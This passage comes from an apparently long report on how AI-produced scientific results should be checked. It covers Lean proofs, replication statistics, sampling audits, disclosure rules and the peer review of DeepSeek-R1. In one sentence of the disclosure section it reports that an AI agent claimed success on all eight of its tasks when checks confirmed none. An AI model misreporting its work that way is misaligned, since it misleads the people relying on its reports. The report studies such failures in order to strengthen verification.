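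Bastounis and colleagues rightly conclude that OpenAI's written proof needs the same peer review as any other, though they do not claim it is wrong. Their warning that Lean verification may give "no confidence" in the written argument seems too strong in this case, since a formal proof that follows most of a paper's lemmas is some evidence that those lemmas hold.

### The impossibility result and its limits

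They also proved that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook contains an equation with whole-number coefficients, several unknowns and a parameter n. It defines q as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(q + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the remark is meaningless unless q exists. For the equation x + y − n = 0, q doesn't exist, because x = n, y = 0 is always a solution. Lean can still accept a translation of the remark, because its standard function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Then q becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the identity holds for a number that the text never defined.

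A faithful translator would have to recognise such cases and refuse. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can decide, for every equation of this kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. This result settled Hilbert's tenth problem, and the task is equivalent to deciding whether a given computer program ever stops (the halting problem). To find out whether q exists, the translator may have to answer that question for infinitely many values of n. Bastounis and his colleagues show that with nine or more unknowns, even a machine that could solve the halting problem would sometimes fail.

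They summarise a stronger version of the result by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem". This applies to a translator that must handle every possible text, including texts designed to defeat it, and implies nothing about any particular paper. Most authors show that a number exists before they use it. A program could refuse to translate texts that don't, which would avoid this mistake but also reject some legitimate texts. People face the same obstacle. The result also doesn't affect the kernel, because checking a finished formal proof is a routine calculation.

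A project at Meta is better evidence of how often translation fails in practice. In spring 2026 its researchers announced that AI had translated much of 26 textbooks into Lean, and Hales lists this among the year's milestones. But Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the translations and disagreed. Jack McCarthy could not find one accurate translation in a book for which Meta reported a success rate of 56%. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. These comments are about individual books and are not a systematic audit, but they concern the statements, where an error does more harm than a changed proof.

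Errors like these can spread because other people build on a library's definitions. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support large-scale formalisation in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), but warn that doing it badly would probably cause "lasting damage".

### Correctness without understanding

Mathematicians generally believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper but complained that they could learn little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans" and did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. Buckmaster, who was hardly neutral, called it "terribly written", but admitted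 that his own rushed paper was not very well written either.

Maynard was also one of 25 Fields medallists who signed a statement on 11 September describing problem-solving as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. OpenAI responded ten days later by announcing an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help it review and share new results. Martin Hairer, who had signed the statement, agreed to join. OpenAI said the group would not advise it on the pace of its research, so the group can't address the rush that Maynard and Buckmaster objected to.

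The complaint was fair in September, two weeks after the release. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, and by late November Lei and Ren had published their simplified version.

The Riemann proof is much harder to understand. Torres reports that Alpöge released only Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, and its second draft, dated 22 November, was 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from one central inequality, which it derives in turn from thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. The Lean proof contains no such assumptions, so the gaps are in the explanation and not in the proof, but they still prevent a reader of the guide from following the whole argument.

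Mathematicians value proofs partly for methods they can use elsewhere. Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is very useful, because many theorems assume it. But a number theorist who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs to understand why it works, and 17 million lines of code that a proof checker has accepted are little help with that.

### What referees still have to do

If a paper comes with a properly checked Lean file, the referee no longer has to decide whether the main theorem is true, which can save years when the proof is long. The referee, or a colleague who knows Lean, should still check that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper and read any definitions that don't come from Mathlib.

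The referee should then read the written argument as if the Lean file didn't exist. A Lean check of the theorem cannot catch errors like the reversed condition in OpenAI's August manuscript. Lemmas that others are likely to cite need particular care, because the formal version may be weaker than the written one, as in Lemma 8.6, or may not exist.

AI can help with this comparison. When Bastounis and his co-authors described their concerns about the two Navier–Stokes passages to GPT-6 Astra, it located each mismatch in just over three minutes. But they had told it where to look, and they found checking its answers by hand delicate and very time-consuming.

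Lean also does not record where an idea came from, so referees have to check the citations, which OpenAI's mathematics papers repeatedly got wrong. They have to judge whether the result is interesting and whether a specialist could learn the method from the text. Gómez-Serrano found the Navier–Stokes paper hard to read, and a referee who agreed could accept the theorem and still send the paper back for rewriting.

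## What independent validation of an AI result should require

Few AI results outside mathematics come with anything like a machine-checkable Lean proof. According to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), AI systems have their best claims to autonomous discovery in mathematics and computing because machines can check the results there, but not in physics, chemistry or biology. People have to check results in those fields, and companies have to decide whether to wait for those checks before announcing a result.

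### Whether to announce first

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that companies now establish what their models can do mainly through press releases and blog posts that highlight selected benchmarks.

Companies have some good reasons to announce results early. Scientists usually credit whoever makes a result public first, so a company that withholds a proof for a year may lose the credit. But a preprint establishes priority just as well as a press call does. A company that isn't ready to show the proof can publish a hash of the file, which is a short code computed from its contents. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, but once the company releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published.

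A company may also have a duty to warn the public early. If a model turns out to be able to design a dangerous virus, waiting a year for peer review would be absurd, and a false alarm would probably do less harm than silence. But this argument applies only to dangerous abilities, and most announcements of discoveries advertise welcome ones. A company can also give a warning without claiming that the result is confirmed.

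Journals are slow by the standards of AI. Microsoft's diagnostic system took sixteen months to get from a blog post to *Science*. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, says that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". This is a reason to post a preprint quickly when the claim concerns one model's score, but a weak excuse for rushing when it concerns an enzyme or a drug, which will be the same next year.

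Open checking can also be faster and more rigorous than refereeing. Outsiders confirmed the Riemann proof in one day and explained LK-99 in 25 days. They had the Lean files for the proof and the recipe for LK-99 from the start, while the laboratories that tried to replicate the cold fusion cell had no recipe.

The main argument for waiting for peer review is that people act on an announcement long before anyone can correct it. Investors buy shares, and rival laboratories change their plans. Headlines reported that Microsoft's system beat doctors four to one, and the fairer comparison appeared only in the refereed paper. But refereeing protects less than people tend to assume. *Nature*'s referees approved both of Ranga Dias's superconductor papers, which were later retracted, while Pfizer announced its vaccine figure a month before the paper came out, and the figure was right.

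Announcing a result before it has been checked also shifts the checking onto outsiders, who often do it unpaid while the company gets the publicity. Companies can solve this problem by funding the checking, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when their donations helped pay the referees of First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished mathematics.

On balance, the timing matters less than what the company releases. If the company releases the artefacts the same day, the public loses little when it announces a result before a journal has accepted the paper. The paper should still go to referees afterwards, in line with the Leiden Declaration. If the company can't release the artefacts, it should let named outsiders examine the result before announcing it, and have them say what they did and didn't see. Longer delays, such as the Clay Institute's two years, are better suited to awarding prizes than to announcing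 results.

### True, new and found by the AI

A company that announces a discovery by its AI claims that the result is true, that nobody had it before, and that the AI found it. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. GPT-5's solutions to ten Erdős problems were correct but not new. Astra's sphere-packing theorem is true, but Steven Miller says the proof depended on an argument from his own paper.

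The evidence needed to show that a result is true depends on the kind of result, not on who produced it. A second laboratory can repeat an experiment without knowing anything about the model that suggested it.

Novelty is harder to establish, because nobody can prove that a search was complete. Mossel adds that a language model's training data is mostly private, can't be searched with any public tool, and may contain the same idea in other words or another language. He also describes how a false claim of novelty can arise without anyone lying. A user asks whether a result is known, the model answers that it found nothing, and the user declares the result new.

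A useful novelty check states where people searched and includes independent verification of a sample, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research. The survey treats a model's check of whether its own work is novel as weak evidence. Expert opinion also has limits. The survey cites a blind study in which researchers rated an AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, and a follow-up in which highly rated ideas did not hold up once people carried them out.

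A quick extra step is to show the result, in confidence, to the people most likely to have found it first. Specialists recognised borrowed ideas in OpenAI's August manuscript within days, so they could have spotted them before the release.

To show that the AI found the result, a company needs a record of what people did. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) argue in *Discovery Foundation Models* for evaluating the whole declared system, including its memory, its tools and any human participation that materially affects its behaviour. On this view, the system that found the ART repeats consisted of Claude, a database, some software and the biologists who picked the enzyme. MIT Technology Review reported a related objection, that companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools, like microscopes. The microscope comparison understates the role of a system such as Robin, which chose the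 hypothesis and planned the experiments, but it is a fair reason to be careful with the word "autonomous".

Mossel also wants to know what the same researchers could have achieved with the same resources but without AI. Companies rarely provide such a comparison, though it need not be expensive. For Robin, it would have been enough to ask a few ophthalmologists for their own list of candidate drugs.

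Who found a result matters least to the people who will use it, such as a patient whose sight improves with a drug. It matters a great deal to customers and investors choosing between AI systems, who are an important audience for these announcements.

### What each kind of result needs

| Kind of result | Artefacts to release | Independent test | When "discovered" is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Written proof, Lean files if they exist, sources of the ideas | Rerun the checker, compare the formal statement with the intended one, read the argument | When specialists have looked for an earlier proof and found none |
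| Computational prediction | All the predictions, code or open access, the date the training data ends, settings for the baselines | Blind test on unpublished answers, or laboratory tests of a random sample | When a laboratory confirms that particular prediction |
| Laboratory finding | Protocol, raw data, materials or sequences, failed runs | Another team repeats the decisive experiment, with controls | After an independent replication, and only for what the experiment showed |
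| Clinical performance | Trial plan dated before the trial, cases, rules for the doctors, patient data under controlled access | Doctors with the system against doctors without it, on ordinary patients | When a trial in clinics that the company doesn't run shows a benefit |

A theorem is proved once a proof checker accepts a proof of the correct statement. Calling it a discovery also requires a literature search to check that it wasn't already known.

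For predictions, the best example of independent validation is still the blind protein-structure contest that AlphaFold 2 won. When a company has to run the comparison itself, it should take as much care with the baseline as with the new system. Ding and colleagues propose that researchers state where the baseline's code came from and how much effort went into tuning it. Such disclosure might have shortened the dispute over Google's chip-design method.

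Laboratory findings depend more on unwritten skills. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) points to the experimenter's regress, a term from the sociology of science. People tend to judge whether a replication was competent by whether it found the effect, even though they are trying to learn whether the effect exists. Supporters and critics of cold fusion argued this way for years. One solution is to agree beforehand on a control that any competent laboratory should pass, such as measuring a known amount of heat, and to count only the laboratories that pass it.

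*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) usefully distinguishes exploratory runs, protocol-valid results and replicated results. An exploratory run can help diagnose a problem but cannot confirm a claim. A protocol-valid result follows a plan that the researchers fixed before they saw any outcomes. The plan includes when to stop and what counts as an independent unit, since ten dishes from one batch of cells are closer to one experiment than to ten. A replicated result has also met a requirement for repetition, through either repeated runs or an independent replication. Repeated runs are too weak a standard for an announcement, because a team that repeats its own experiment will probably repeat any mistake it made.

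In clinical work the benefit of giving doctors a system may be small, so the trial has to be big. Suppose clinicians make a diagnostic error in 20% of visits, and a tool cuts errors by 16%, as OpenAI and Penda Health reported. The rate falls to 16.8%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.168 × 0.832) ÷ (0.2 − 0.168)² ≈ 2,300 visits.

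In practice it needs more visits, because visits to the same clinician resemble each other. Microsoft's 304 journal cases were more than enough to show a gap of 47 percentage points but would be far too few to show a gap of three.

### How much one replication adds

Asking for a replication may look fussy when the first result is already statistically significant. But suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true. A laboratory tests them all with 80% power, which means that it detects 80% of the true effects, and with a 5% false positive rate. If π is the share of hypotheses that are true, the share of positive results that are true is

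0.8π ÷ (0.8π + 0.05(1 − π)).

With π = 0.01 this is about 14%. An independent replication puts the surviving hypotheses through the same filter again.

| Stage | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Positive in the first test | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Positive again in one replication | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Positive again in a second replication | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

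About six in seven of the first positive results are false, even though nobody did anything wrong. A failed replication lowers the chance that a hypothesis is true from 14% to about 3%. But each round of testing also misses a fifth of the true effects.

These figures hold only if errors in the second test are unrelated to errors in the first. Suppose a fifth of the false positives come from a flaw in the assay, such as compounds that glow by themselves, and the second laboratory uses the same assay. About ten false results then pass every time, and only 35% of the results that test positive twice are true. A different kind of measurement is therefore more useful than repeating the same one.

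The starting figure of 1% is only an assumption, and a system with good judgement would propose a higher share of true hypotheses. If 10% of its hypotheses were true, 64% of the first positive results would be true. Readers can't make even a rough estimate like this unless the company reports how many hypotheses it tested.

### Checking a sample of a large batch

Nobody can replicate hundreds of thousands of results, but an outsider can thoroughly check a random sample. If 5% of a large batch were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 results without an error would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if 59 randomly chosen results are all right, the outsider can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the batch are wrong.

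The size of the batch hardly matters. A sample of 59 would be enough for GNoME's 381,000 crystals or for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. A stricter limit requires more checks, roughly 3 divided by the highest acceptable error rate, so showing that fewer than 1% of results are wrong takes 299. An outsider who wants to allow for one error in the sample can check 93 results instead of 59, but has to decide this before starting.

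The sample has to be random, and the company shouldn't draw it. If 5% of the results are wrong, checking a random sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A-Lab attempted nearly that many compounds, 58, but they weren't a random sample of GNoME's list, so they can't give an error rate for it. The sample also has to be larger if referees miss errors. If they notice only 70% of them, a 5% error rate looks like 3.5%, and the same 95% chance requires a sample of 85.

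Even a good result could still leave about 19,000 mistakes, just under 5% of the 381,000 crystals, so a chemist would still have to test any crystal they wanted to use.

### Proposals for disclosure

Mossel proposes that a discovery attributed to an AI should count as scientifically valid only if four things are public: the code that trained the model, the training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the full transcript of prompts and responses. He wants the context for every chat that contributed, since many models carry summaries from one chat to the next. He thinks the training data is perhaps the most important of the four.

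Requiring access to a model's training data is about right for deciding whether the model reasoned its way to a result or remembered it. It is far too strict as a test of validity, because the Riemann hypothesis is proved even though Claude is a closed model. Mossel acknowledges that the major commercial language models don't come with their training data, and names IBM's Granite models as an exception. Searching the data wouldn't always show whether a model had remembered a result. Astra's proof about non-sofic groups combined ideas from two earlier papers, so a search for a near-copy of the whole argument might have found nothing.

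A cheaper substitute is the training corpus card proposed in *Dead Science Walking* (2026). The card lists the sources of the data, the date it ends, how the developers handled retracted papers, and whether the system's own reports can come back to it later as apparently independent evidence. It also gives the null-result coverage:

negative, null or failed findings ÷ all empirical findings in the corpus.

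A system trained only on successes will probably overestimate what works. The card's most useful entry for judging novelty is the end date of the training data, because a model can't have memorised something that appeared later. But outsiders have to trust the company's description unless they can compare the card with the data.

Ding and colleagues published a more practical checklist in August 2026, along with an audit of 24 research systems.

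| Disclosure | Systems that made it |
|---|---|
| Where people intervened | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Code | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| How the researchers selected the result | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 of 24 (38%) |

The checklist has three further items that the paper did not measure: the source and strength of the baseline, an evaluator other than the system that produced the result, and hypotheses registered in advance. It also sets a minimum standard of evidence. For example, a trace must include the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs needed to reconstruct the run, so a screenshot or a selected transcript doesn't count. There is good reason to be strict, since in one case the paper cites, an agent reported success on all eight of its tasks when checks confirmed none.

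The percentages are rough. One person did the main coding. A second coder worked from the abstracts of ten systems and agreed with only 60% of the first coder's judgements about novelty and selection. Nobody tested whether the released code runs. Most of the systems come from computing research, where sharing code is normal, so company announcements in biology or medicine may well do worse.

Checklists also have a more basic weakness, which is that a company could satisfy every item and still be wrong. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that the replication crisis left science with no small, stable set of signals that separates good work from bad. Practices such as registering a study in advance are useful prompts for thought but don't certify the result. A checklist therefore works better as a condition for starting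 a review than as a replacement for one.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers of badges for safety claims, which avoid a choice between full openness and none. The scheme would suit discoveries too. Normally the artefacts are public. If releasing them would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine them, and the claim gets strong but qualified support. If that is also impossible, the company may still mention the claim but can't base a strong conclusion on it. Under this rule, Google could have shown its private chip blocks to a panel. If it refused, it could report that it uses the method, but not that the method is "superior or comparable" to human experts.

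Voluntary disclosure rules probably won't be enough. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose the use of a language model, and that disclosure lowers a paper's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. It argues that disclosure should be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. AI companies advertise the AI's role, but they have a similar incentive not to disclose failed attempts and human help.

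### What is feasible with a closed model

Companies are unlikely to publish the weights of their best models, and some have reasonable security concerns. Secrecy also makes people trust them less. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre said he was giving up Claude altogether, even though Anthropic denied learning from his chats. Outsiders can still check a good deal if the company prepares before the run.

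One step is to keep a frozen copy of the exact model. Companies update most major models continually, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its own experiment, as Mossel points out. An outside tester also needs the version the claim is about. OpenAI reported that the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 blocked every serious cybersecurity attack its testers had verified. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test that final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own report.

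The company can also give the logs to a third party, such as a university library, on the day the run ends. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests keeping the full reasoning traces, data and code of AI scientists, at least temporarily, so that people can check for incompetence or fraud. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work produced about 130 billion output tokens. At roughly four characters each, that is about half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody could read it all, but an examiner could search it for the names of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to see whether the agents had used their papers.

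A common format would help. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* notes that standards exist for describing models and datasets and for recording where data came from, but that none combines all of these for a scientific result.

To count failed attempts, the company should deposit a list of problems before it starts and later report what happened with each. This takes very little work. Without that record, readers can't tell whether a success reflects the model's skill or just many attempts. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5% false positive rate, has a 64% chance of getting at least one positive result. A proof that passes a checker is correct however many attempts came before it, but customers still need to know how often the model fails.

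Outside testers can send questions to a model that stays on the company's computers, so the company doesn't have to hand over the weights. Some runs are cheap enough to repeat in full. OpenAI put the token cost of its ten August results at about $2,000, so an outside team could have repeated the set five times for about $10,000 and seen how often the model succeeded. Nobody will spend millions of dollars to repeat the Navier–Stokes run just to see who deserves the credit. A tester could instead get weaker evidence, though still much better than none, by giving the frozen model a few smaller problems with unpublished answers or by restarting the run from a late stage.

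### What referees changed in the DeepSeek-R1 paper

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released its language model R1 in January 2025 with a preprint and let anyone download the weights. *Nature* published the refereed version on 17 September. R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

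The main claim was that a model can learn to reason by trial and error. During training it makes several attempts at a mathematics or coding problem and gets a reward for each correct final answer, without seeing worked solutions. If every attempt fails, it learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems, so what the base model learned from matters a good deal.

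In response to the referees, the team toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and added technical details about its training data and safety. The supplementary material also disclosed for the first time that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

According to the supplement, the team tried to keep test questions out of the training data by deleting any text that shared a sequence of ten words or word fragments with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, but the team admits that the method misses paraphrases. The base model's data ran to July 2024, months after the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest on which R1 scored 79.8%. R1's similar score of 78.8% on a Chinese olympiad held after that date is more reliable evidence, because the questions didn't exist when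 the data collection ended.

The referees also raised the rumour that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. The team replied that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by those models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be 100% sure. He was more impressed that other laboratories had got good results with the method, which suggested that DeepSeek hadn't needed to use OpenAI's output. The open release therefore did more to answer this question than the review did. The training data remained unpublished, however, and *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critical response, called for mandatory documentation of data and independent audits.

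Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). But he thinks it is generally impossible to tell whether a model solved a problem by reasoning or from memory. He also doubts that the text R1 writes before an answer shows how it reached that answer. The training rewards everything the model wrote on the way to a correct answer, including the dead ends.

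Even after peer review, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) leans towards the more flattering interpretation. It describes an "aha moment" in which the model began to write "wait" much more often, and praises "the power and beauty of RL" (reinforcement learning). It is more sober about safety, rating the model's inherent safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and warning that further training by users could weaken its protections. People had already downloaded the model 10.9 million times when this assessment appeared in *Nature*.
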